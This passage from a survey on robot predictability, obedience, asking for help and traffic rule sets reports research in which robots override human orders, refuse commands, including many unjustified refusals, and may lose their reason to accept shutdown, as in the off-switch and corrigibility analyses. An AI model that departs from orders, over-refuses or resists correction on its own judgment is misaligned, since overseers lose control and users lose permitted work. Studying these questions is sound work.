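The experiment doesn't fully separate predictability from capability. The unpredictable robots made mistakes on 30% of commands, while one of the predictable versions made none and the other erred on only one kind of turn. People may have disliked the number of mistakes as much as their randomness, and a longer pause between commands could mean that nothing needed correcting. Each group also had only five or six people. Mubin and Bartneck note that the robot was a servant in this game, and that earlier work found an unpredictable robot more engaging as an opponent.

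### A penalty for surprising others

Robots that share a space also have to predict each other. Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, start from robots that use a prediction model to guess where others will go. Such a robot can run the same model on itself to estimate where the others expect it to go, and then avoid straying too far from that. At each future step k, its planner adds up

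Jₖ + γᵏ λ KL(qₖ ‖ pₖ)

where Jₖ is the ordinary cost of the step, qₖ is where the robot plans to be, and pₖ is where the model predicts it will be. Both are spread over a range of positions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows as they separate. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of half a metre, for example, it is 2 when their centres are one metre apart and 8 when they are two metres apart. The weight λ determines how much being predictable matters, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant steps count for less.

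The researchers measured *planning effort*, the average amount by which a robot changes its plan from one moment to the next. A robot has to replan more when events keep differing from what it predicted. In one simulation, robots at the corners of a square swapped places with those opposite, which works smoothly only if they all pass on the same side. Over 50 runs, a modest penalty reduced planning effort from 2.12 to 0.52, and doubling the penalty reduced it to 0.50.

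They also simulated traffic. In the first two tests below, all the cars used the same method. In the other four, one simulated car drove among recordings of human drivers.

| Test | No penalty | Moderate penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlocks at a T-junction | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Deadlocks when merging lanes | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Collisions at the first crossing | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Collisions at the second crossing | 87% | 0% | 23% |
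| Collisions at an intersection | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Collisions in an emergency scene | 53% | 0% | 0% |

A deadlock began when two cars both hesitated, which led the model to predict more hesitation from each. With the penalty, the cars settled on the model's prediction of who would go first. But planning effort rose by about 70% in both deadlock tests, even with the moderate penalty. Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute the rise to predictions that didn't follow the shape of the road. The effort may also have risen because a car stuck in a deadlock has little to replan, in which case low planning effort would be a poor sign of good coordination.

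Too much weight on predictability makes a robot less capable. At the second crossing, the average distance the car covered fell from 76 metres without a penalty for unpredictability to 55 and then 38 metres as the penalty increased. In another simulation, a robot had to reach goal B while an observer was 70% sure that it was heading for goal A. With a high penalty, the robot never reached B. It moved as the observer expected, which strengthened the observer's mistaken belief and increased the penalty for turning towards B.

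The observer in these tests was always a computer model. The human drivers appeared only as recordings, so they couldn't brake, swerve or be surprised. The method works best when everyone shares a prediction model. The carts in one warehouse could share one, but a person walking among them has only their own expectations.

### Known goals and few options

Planning further ahead made the robot behind the U-shaped wall harder for a bystander to predict. Fisac's and Dragan's experiments show that planning can also make a robot easier to predict, if the planner takes into account what the observer will infer. But the observer's task was easier in these experiments than it would be in most places where people meet robots.

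Participants guessing the robot's goal chose among only a few objects, usually two. Dragan and Srinivasa show that when three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because swerving either way would suggest one of the others. In the route experiment, people knew every target and knew that the robot would visit each of them once. After the robot visits its first target, 24 orders remain if there are five targets in total, and 362,880 if there are ten. Fisac and colleagues can approximate the sum over possible endings by considering only the most efficient ones, but they expect people to reason about only a short sequence of actions.

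The tasks were also short, so the results don't show what people would learn over a month. Practice might help, since Dragan and Srinivasa mention preliminary evidence that people can get used to how a robot moves, though much less well when the motion is unnatural. A pedestrian surprised by a robotaxi also may not know where it is going or what its options are.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), which deals with algorithms rather than robots, suggests that recognising a machine's aim is often harder than working out what follows from it. When an algorithm's aim matched a compact idea that people already had, 61% of participants formed a largely or completely correct picture of it, compared with under 1% otherwise. People with the right picture rarely had trouble applying it. Yet 8% of participants predicted the algorithm correctly at least 80% of the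 time even though their picture had little or nothing to do with how it worked. Someone can therefore predict a machine well in familiar cases for the wrong reasons, and a short experiment may not detect this.

A robot can also inform people without planning an expressive movement. The tea robot could have announced "blue cup", and the route robot could have displayed a numbered list, but neither experiment compared movement with such messages. Fisac and colleagues point out that speech or text may be unsuitable outdoors or in a busy factory, but in a quiet pharmacy a screen might work as well as expressive movement without lengthening the route.

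A robot's clear movements help only if people can use what they convey. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes an experiment in which people met a robot in a hallway. Some versions of the robot showed where it was going, and others showed which side it would pass on. The researchers expected the passing side to be more useful, which makes sense for someone walking toward the robot. As the title indicates, the effect of the robot's movement depended on what it expressed and on whether the person was distracted.

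### Robots that learned to move from examples

Many newer robots learn their movements from recorded demonstrations. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) adapted Dragan's distinction to a *diffusion policy*, a learned program that refines random movements into a path. They trained the policy on 200 simulated demonstrations for each task, then left it unchanged while they trained two small add-ons, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth.

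Before the robot moves, a simple rule chooses between the add-ons. The program draws an ellipse around the route to the goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its movement. Otherwise its goal is already obvious, so it takes the efficient path. An engineer can check this rule without understanding the learned part. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) instead lets the user set how legible the motion is.

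Jacquet Crétides and colleagues report that an arm choosing between two objects and a wheeled robot choosing between two places moved more clearly in ambiguous scenes and efficiently elsewhere. However, they scored legibility by how far the robot stayed from the wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, which limited how inefficient the motion could be, showed that a computed legibility score can keep rising after people have stopped guessing any better.

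Learned robots also fail in ways unrelated to which object they are reaching for, so someone who knows the target may still not foresee the failure. For *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), researchers put a robot arm controlled by a diffusion policy in a university lobby, where it placed soup cans on a shelf. It usually succeeded, but sometimes hovered over a can without grasping it, pushed the can into the shelf, or dropped it. The researchers asked visitors what information would help them decide whether such a robot was reliable enough to use at home.

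Some robots run by learned programs can display a prediction of what will happen. The program in *GreenWAM* (2026) predicts a short video of the scene along with each group of actions. In one failed attempt in a familiar setting, the video correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order, so someone watching it might have stopped the robot in time. In a failed attempt in unfamiliar surroundings, where an onlooker would most need the preview, the predicted scene drifted away from what happened.

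*Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) directly tests whether such videos help anyone spot a coming mistake better than they could from the current scene and the planned actions alone. The researchers had planned to have people label the videos but used two AI models instead. They found no measurable benefit, but the models' labels were too unreliable to be conclusive, so it is still unknown whether a person watching the videos would have done better.

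## When a robot should follow orders

The people in those experiments had to work out from a robot's movements what it would do next. Someone who has just given a robot an order has much less to work out if the robot obeys. If a pharmacist tells the medicine robot to take the long corridor, she can predict its route without knowing how it plans. A visitor who didn't hear the order can't, and even the pharmacist gains little if the order was a mistake.

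Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse what people gain and lose when a robot may depart from their orders. In their model, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot then chooses what to do. Both are meant to serve the person's preferences, which the person knows and the robot has to infer from the orders. The value of an action a in situation s is

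R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

where φ lists the features of the action, such as how long it takes, and θ says how much the person cares about each. The person sometimes makes mistakes, and orders action a with a probability proportional to exp(R(s, a) ÷ β). If β is close to 0, nearly every order is the best one. If β is very large, the orders are random. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

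### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

If oₙ is the order in round n and aₙ is what the robot does, the paper defines

Obedience: Oₙ = P(aₙ = oₙ)

Autonomy advantage: Δₙ = E[R(sₙ, aₙ) − R(sₙ, oₙ)]

Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the average extra value the person gets from the robot compared with one that always obeys. Obedience also measures predictability for someone who knows only her own order and expects the robot to follow it, because it is how often her prediction will be right.

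Milli and colleagues prove several results for a simplified case in which an action in one round doesn't affect later rounds. The first four assume that the robot's model of the person is correct:

- If Δ > 0, then O < 1. A robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders.
- The best possible robot averages over all the preferences that could explain the orders so far, weighted by their probability, and takes the best action for that average. Its advantage is never negative: Δₙ ≥ 0 in every round.
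- This robot always obeys if and only if the person always gives the best order.
- If a robot's estimate of θ converges on the truth, Δₙ approaches the average value lost through the person's mistakes, and Oₙ approaches the probability that an order is the best one.

In the long run, people who give poor orders have the most to gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys. They also wait longer for the benefit, because poor orders are weak evidence of what they want.

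### An order worth ignoring, and one worth following

Suppose the pharmacist wants the medicine robot either to be quick or to keep away from visitors, and doesn't change her mind. The short corridor is worth 2 points if she wants speed, the long corridor is worth 2 points if she wants the robot away from visitors, and each is worth 0 otherwise. With β = 2, she gives the right order 73% of the time. If the robot starts by treating both preferences as equally likely, each order multiplies the odds in favour of the matching preference by e, or about 2.7.

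She orders the short corridor three times and then the long one. The odds that she wants speed are now e³⁻¹, or 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. Obeying the latest order has an expected value of 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 points, compared with 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 for taking the short corridor, so departing from the order gains 1.52. Over many trips, an obedient robot would earn 1.46 points a trip and one that had learned her preference would earn 2, so the autonomy advantage rises to 0.54. Obedience falls to 73%, which means the robot disobeys on roughly one trip in four.

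Suppose she ordered the long corridor because the robot was carrying glass bottles, which would break on a raised threshold in the short one. The robot's list of features includes time and visitors but not breakage, so it makes the same calculation as before and takes the short corridor. If the long corridor was really worth 2 points and the short one −10, the robot has lost 12 points, as much as it could expect to gain by disobeying about eight orders like the earlier one.

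Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still had an advantage. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

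They also recommend a simpler way of inferring preferences, called maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make the past orders most probable and ignores any initial estimate of them. A robot that uses it follows the first order it receives as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best one. It also acts the same way if its designers have misjudged how error-prone the person is, which the theoretically best robot may not. This makes the maximum-likelihood robot easier to predict, though not necessarily right. Suppose the robot began 90% sure that the pharmacist wanted it away from visitors. After the same four orders, the best robot would take the long corridor with the correct β of 2, but the short one with a β of 1. The maximum-likelihood robot would take the short corridor in both cases.

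The robot can check for missing features by obeying its first ten orders and counting how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have rejected more than a few, its model is probably wrong, and it should keep obeying. This worked in the simulations, but it would not save the glass bottles. Every order the pharmacist gives fits one of the two preferences on the robot's list, so the order about the bottles looks to the robot like an ordinary mistake.

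### Three experiments with a searching robot

Milli's robots existed only in simulation. In *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005) had people direct real wheeled robots they couldn't see. In *safe mode*, the person steered with a joystick and the robot intervened only to prevent collisions. In *shared mode*, the robot found its own way and the person could redirect it.

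The first experiment involved 107 visitors to a science exposition, aged 3 to 78 with an average age of 14. They had 60 seconds to find five objects, including two mannequins, a stuffed dog and a mock bomb. People using shared mode found 2.87 objects on average, and those using safe mode found 2.35. The difference was statistically significant.

One possible explanation was that steering had overloaded people. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore divided the work among teams of six, with two people driving, two reading the map and two operating the camera. The 120 participants, nearly all school students, had to find three mannequins in a maze. Teams took 467 seconds on average in shared mode, compared with 641 in safe mode. They also moved the joystick less in shared mode, which the researchers used as a measure of workload, but that measure favours shared mode because the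 person has less steering to do.

Shared-mode teams also made fewer errors, 16.8 compared with 25.1 in safe mode. The joystick vibrated whenever a driver kept pushing towards something the robot had already refused to approach, and each vibration counted as an error. The count therefore measures how often the driver failed to understand what the robot was doing. But the error rates were nearly the same, at 2.2 a minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode, so shared-mode teams made fewer errors mainly because they finished sooner.

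The second experiment tested whether better information would reduce these misunderstandings. All 64 participants used safe mode and had three minutes to explore as much of the maze as they could. Half had video, and the other half had a three-dimensional map built from the robot's sensor data. Video can mislead a driver at a doorway, because the door frame leaves the picture before the robot is through. The robot then stops for an obstacle that the driver can't see. The two groups explored about the same area, but those with the map made 11.0 errors instead of 14.3 and sent 14% fewer joystick commands. The map made the robot easier to understand without changing its rules or reducing its capability.

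The robot also caused trouble by acting unexpectedly. In an earlier test, it automatically began a manoeuvre to free itself when it was stuck. Some drivers didn't realise what it was doing and steered against it, which Bruemmer and colleagues call a "fight for control". The researchers then changed the program so that the robot asked permission first. They had designed its collision avoidance to be predictable, so the robot slowed gradually and always stopped about two inches from an obstacle, whatever speed the driver commanded. Even so, the joystick errors show that drivers didn't always understand why the robot had intervened.

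Some drivers came to trust the robot more than their teammates. When the map readers told them to turn, they refused and said it was better to let the robot choose. The drivers were beginners doing short tasks, so the experiments don't show whether that trust would have lasted or been justified.

### Different misunderstandings as autonomy rises

Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen studied people with a longer and more complicated task in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007). They observed scientists in Pittsburgh who were using a robot called Zoë to look for life in Chile's Atacama Desert. When the robot had little autonomy, most misunderstandings arose because the scientists didn't know enough about its surroundings, or about what had happened in the desert, to interpret the data it sent back. When it had more autonomy, they were more often confused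 about why it had made a particular decision.

The two problems need different remedies. A scientist may be able to tell from a wider photograph why a picture is dark, but not why the robot photographed one rock and skipped the next. For that, the scientist needs a tool like Crosscheck, which shows the constraints behind choices in Perseverance's schedule. Stubbs and her co-authors followed a single project, so changes other than the robot's autonomy may have contributed to the shift.

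### When the order itself is wrong

A robot that obeys every order also carries out bad ones. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares simulated robots that receive a mixture of safe and unsafe commands. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. A simple rule that refused risky commands reduced this to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. A robot that had learned when to refuse had an unsafe rate of 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode, and 78% of its refusals were justified. It therefore made roughly four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with one for the simple rule. A person working with the learned robot would be safer but would find it harder to get an order carried out.

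*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it isn't safe. Few people would want it to obey. In another example, a passenger orders a robotic taxi to make an illegal U-turn to get to hospital faster. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. The paper calls for a chain of command through which a user can override a refusal. But the passenger may be wrong about the traffic, just as the taxi may be wrong about the emergency, so someone has to decide in advance who may override what. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants partly to deal with situations the car can't resolve, and similar questions arise over human control of weapons.

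### Why a robot should still accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to stop it. The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, a robot that serves the person's preferences never does worse by letting them decide, and does better if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

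Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 75% chance of being worth 4 points and a 25% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 3 − 2 = 1 point on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting an infallible person decide is worth 3, because they will stop the action whenever it is bad. If the person decides wrongly 40% of the time, the value falls to 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, the same as acting at once. If the person is even less reliable, the robot does better to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

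The robot therefore needs roughly the right amount of uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too sure has little reason to let a fallible person stop it, while one that is too unsure defers so often that it isn't much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when people are fallible, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

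Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this protection depends on the robot's model being right. If programmers misdescribe what people value, the robot may lose its reason to follow a shutdown command. The pharmacist's robot, for example, could ask whether she meant her order before departing from it. By its own calculation, a reliable answer would raise the expected value from 1.76 to 2, so asking is worthwhile only if the interruption subtracts less than 0.24 points. After five orders for the short corridor and one for the long one, that limit drops to 0.036, and the robot will probably not ask. Its calculation leaves out the glass bottles, which are the best reason to ask.

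Carey suggests that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified module rather than on the robot's whole model of what people value. The module is a safety monitor, and a person decides when it acts. A designer could treat other orders similarly, with a fixed rule that the robot must either carry out an order or ask about it, never substitute another action. This rule resembles the Mars rovers' guarded arc, a move the rover makes exactly as written or not at all. With such a rule, the pharmacist could predict that the robot would either take the long corridor or check with her first. The rule would have saved the bottles, but the robot would also ask some unnecessary questions.

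*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) concludes from simplified models that a robot designed to help people achieve their goals would make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better if they know its response. The robot would also ask for confirmation, to allow for human mistakes.

The case for correction is strongest when a robot can safely wait for a person to answer. A robot in a corridor or on Mars usually can, but a car in fast traffic may need to move before anyone answers.

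### Knowing when to ask

A robot that asks about everything is hardly more useful than a remote-controlled one, so researchers have tried to make robots ask only when they need to. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, did this for a robot arm that placed cups in bins and inserted blocks into holes. It goes through these steps:

1. The arm's control program proposes ten possible movements.
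2. A second program predicts the result of each one, and an AI model describes the results in words.
3. Another AI model estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction, and also gives a probability to "none of the above".
4. The robot discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
5. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person which is right. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm.

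The instruction "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" doesn't specify whether the speaker is left-handed. If the left hole has a probability of 45%, the right hole 40% and "none of the above" 15%, a threshold of 20% rules out only "none of the above". Both holes remain, so the robot asks the speaker which one to use.

Yuan and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses practice cases with known answers. They calculated a score for each of 80 cases by subtracting from 1 the lowest probability that the model had given to any correct option. They wanted the robot to keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time, so they took the 69th smallest score (81 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the threshold is 1 − 0.8, or 20%. The 85% guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the practice cases and the descriptions of the results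 are accurate. Both conditions may fail in unfamiliar surroundings, where a robot is most likely to need help.

In the block task, a person had to guide the arm for 5% of its steps, compared with 6% when a person watched constantly and intervened at will, and 26% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. But the researchers counted a question as a single step, so these figures largely leave out the burden of being interrupted. *INSIGHT* (2025), which uses the uncertainty in a robot's own outputs to decide when it needs help, found that a program that learned from how this uncertainty changed over time was more reliable than conformal prediction, which was useful mainly as a baseline.

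### Busy and uninformed helpers

Someone also has to notice the robot's request for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by a fixed rule and one with alerts triggered by a learned rule. The fixed rule triggered an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The learned rule took into account how well the robot was likely to do alone and whether a person's help was likely to improve the result.

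| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Without alerts, people found it difficult to divide their attention between the robot and the photographs. The robot explored the most with the learned rule, and it interrupted people less often than with the fixed rule. The differences in trust were not statistically significant, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule scored slightly higher because it matched what people expected. People could see that the robot had stopped and guess that an alert was coming.

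Waiting for help still took a good deal of time. With the learned rule, the robot took an average of 11 seconds after an alert to start making progress again, or about two minutes in total over a ten-minute session. A person supervising ten such robots would get an alert every 5.6 seconds. Most of the robots would spend much of their time waiting unless they needed help less often.

A person who answers a robot's request for help may not know enough to give it. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online game with 240 people, some of whom wrote a robot's requests for help while others tried to carry them out. Helpers who had information such as the names of the robot's parts succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those without it, even though the writers knew what their readers might lack. In a separate test,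 requests written by AI language models led to success rates of 73.9% for helpers with the information and 57.5% for those without it.

Helpers could not ask questions about a request, and letting them do so would probably have prevented some failures. In the repair task, uninformed helpers did better when a request described the shape or colour of a part as well as naming it. A visitor who finds the medicine robot stuck could probably act on "please move the blue trolley in front of me", but not on "obstruction at node 14".

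## Small sets of traffic rules for machines

An autonomous vehicle can't ask a person what to do each time another vehicle comes close, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will handle most encounters. Other road users can learn a short list of rules more easily than a long one. Researchers have looked for the smallest sufficient set of rules both for robots on a circular track and for cars on public roads.

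### A ring of stations

*Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) studies automated vehicles that move round a ring of stations on an assembly line. At each step, every vehicle moves one station forward (clockwise), moves one back, or waits. Two vehicles at the same station count as a collision. Each vehicle can detect whether the two stations ahead and the two behind are free.

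A *social law* is a set of restrictions that a designer places on all the vehicles beforehand, so that they have less need to negotiate. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz define three qualities that such a law can have:

- A law is *useful* if it prevents every collision as long as all the vehicles obey it, and still lets each vehicle reach any station, whatever the others lawfully do.
- A useful law is *minimal* if the designer can't lift any of its restrictions, without adding others, and still have a useful law.
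- A useful law is *simple* if the designer can't make it useful with fewer distinctions, by merging situations that it treats differently.

The clockwise law requires every vehicle to move forward at every step. The look-behind law lets a vehicle wait unless another is directly behind it, and lets it move back only if both stations behind it are free.

| Nearest vehicle behind | Clockwise law allows | Look-behind law allows |
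|---|---|---|
| One station back | Forward | Forward |
| Two stations back | Forward | Forward, wait |
| Further back | Forward | Forward, wait, back |

Both laws are useful. The clockwise law is simple because it applies the same rule in every situation, but it isn't minimal, since a vehicle with nobody close behind could safely wait. The look-behind law is minimal. For example, if it also let a vehicle move back when another was two stations behind, both could enter the station between them. But it isn't simple, because it distinguishes three kinds of situation instead of one.

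No law for this ring is both minimal and simple. If a law distinguishes several situations, a designer can always replace it with the simpler clockwise law. A law that allows the same two or more moves everywhere can't prevent every collision, and one that allows a single move everywhere is stricter than necessary. This conflict depends on the layout. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show that a known law for robots on a grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse, is both minimal and simple.

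### Short lists and few restrictions

In ordinary speech, either law for the ring could be called minimal, the clockwise law because it has the shortest list of rules and the look-behind law because it forbids less.

Suppose a ring has twelve stations numbered like a clock face, with vehicles at 12, 1 and 5. To deliver a part to station 4, the vehicle at 5 needs eleven moves under the clockwise law and one under the look-behind law. The look-behind law also lets it stand still to be loaded unless another vehicle comes up directly behind, while the clockwise law never lets it stop.

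A worker beside the track can predict much less under the look-behind law than under the clockwise law. Under the clockwise law, the three vehicles have only one possible combination of moves at the next step, and after ten steps the vehicle that started at station 5 will be at station 3. Under the look-behind law, the vehicle at station 1 has to move forward, but those at 12 and 5 each have three options, so there are nine combinations. After ten steps, the vehicle that started at station 5 could be at any of the twelve stations.

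The vehicles can still predict what they need to. A vehicle directly behind another can predict that the one ahead will move out of its way. But the law only protects vehicles from each other, so a vehicle may reverse while a worker is reaching across the track behind it.

Vehicles also need less equipment to follow simple laws. The clockwise law requires no sensors, whereas a faulty rear sensor could make a vehicle break the look-behind law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this to overtaking on a country road. Drivers may normally overtake if nothing is coming, but at night, with unreliable headlamps, a ban on overtaking would probably be better.

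Finding a minimal law can be hard. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a designer can allow even one more action in one situation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large system. They also give a fast method for cases where each vehicle already has a planned sequence of moves and the law only has to protect those plans.

### Five rules for the road

Self-driving cars share public roads with drivers who don't follow any designer's rules. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a rule set for this setting called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

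They wanted rules because testing alone would take too long. By their estimate, human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a self-driving car was a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the software. Nor can any car guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes one. Its rules, in paraphrase, are:

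1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

RSS turns these rules into distances and required reactions. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2B)}

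where

- d is the gap between the two cars, in metres
- v is the speed of the car behind, and u the speed of the car ahead
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time, the delay before the car behind starts to brake
- a is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that delay
- b is the least braking that the car behind will then apply
- B is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead.

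The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop if it is speeding up when the trouble begins. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² at most. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time. In the worst case, it covers 10.4 metres before it brakes, by which time it is going 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the gap is about 24 metres.

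When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the car behind to make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this works is short. Before one car can hit another from behind, the gap must first become unsafe. If the car behind responds properly from that moment and the car ahead brakes no harder than *B*, the formula guarantees enough room to stop.

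The car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors warn that adding a seemingly sensible requirement to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind would break this method, because the car could then have to accelerate and brake at once. The five rules are short, but the paper uses more than fifteen formal definitions to make them precise, including extra ones for junctions, where the simpler definitions can conflict.

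### What the assumptions cost

The formula's result depends heavily on what the designer assumes about braking. The table below uses the same speeds, response time and acceleration as before. The last column shows how many five-metre cars one lane could carry per hour if each kept exactly the safe gap.

| Braking by the car behind (m/s²) | Hardest braking ahead (m/s²) | Safe gap (metres) | Cars per hour |
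|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 24 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 10 | 48 | 1,350 |
| 4 | No limit | 68 | 980 |
| 2 | 8 | 101 | 680 |

If the designer assumes no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the car has to treat every moving car in front as if it were standing still. This covers every case, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Too little caution is also a problem. A car that keeps a 43-metre gap may be five metres short of the room it needs if the one ahead brakes at 10 m/s², and its designers could still say it had followed the rule.

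Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. The values could differ between robots and people, and between dry and icy roads.

### Criticisms and replies

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can fail when the car behind has the better brakes. The original proof assumes this never happens, so it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s follows one doing 20 m/s. The car behind waits half a second without accelerating and then brakes at 8 m/s², while the one ahead brakes at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of about 21 metres, based on the cars just touching once both have stopped. But with that gap, the faster car would hit the slower one after about 2.4 seconds, while both were still moving.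 The gap should have been 23.5 metres. The paper adds a second calculation to catch such cases.

Koopman and colleagues think a harder problem is that nobody knows the true values. Hills, bends, worn tyres and wet or overheated brakes can make a car stop more slowly than its designers assumed, and the car ahead may have better brakes than usual. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be safe more often, but few people would want to use it. They propose dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as "dry and flat" or "icy and downhill", each with its own values. The proof then holds within each part, but it remains uncertain whether the car has correctly identified which part it is in. Weast worked at Intel, which was using RSS in test cars with Mobileye, so this criticism came partly from within the project.

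*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) objects that drivers won't all follow RSS exactly all the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise roads without accidents only if everyone complies, so the objection undermines that promise. It weakens their claim about an individual car less, because that claim depends on the car's own response and on limits to what others do. The fifth rule also requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes where it can. If a neighbouring car keeps drifting into its lane, it must brake or move aside, as long as it still responds properly to everyone else.

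RSS also assigns responsibility for a collision to whoever failed to respond properly. According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), this can put the blame on a driver who helped other people by breaking the rules. The fifth rule doesn't fully answer this objection, because it allows only evasive moves that don't violate the other constraints.

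Another concern is the effect on traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which it considers desirable on the road but unhelpful for finding difficult test cases. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS's following-distance rule to aircraft in urban flight corridors, notes that RSS makes no guarantee about traffic flow. Mobileye's follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), claims to eliminate accidents without reducing traffic flow. It extends the proof to any pattern of braking, including one that limits how suddenly the braking force changes, and applies it to systems that assist human drivers. Again, the guarantee holds only when everyone complies.

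In a newer approach, the car adjusts the values as it drives. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model that interprets images to classify the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting every two seconds. A fixed table assigns each surface a level of grip, and poor visibility increases the following distance. A separate planner, which recalculates 20 times a second, may then choose any action within the resulting limits.

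In simulation, the car followed another car that braked hard to a stop. With adjustable limits, it completed all 54 runs safely. With limits fixed for a dry road in clear daylight, it succeeded in 81.5% of all runs but only half of those on snow, where it usually kept enough distance but braked and steered too hard for the surface and slid out of its lane. With no such limits, it succeeded in 51.9% of all runs and 5.6% of those on snow.

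These results depend on correct labels. The AI model got all four right in 98.3% of its test images, but those images came from the same simulator as its training images, and the snow was a texture laid over the road. At 20 m/s, a car travels 40 metres between labels. If the model mistakes snow for dry asphalt, the planner will follow the wrong limits. A pedestrian would also find it harder to predict when the car will brake, because that now depends on how the model classifies the scene.

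### A standard for the assumptions

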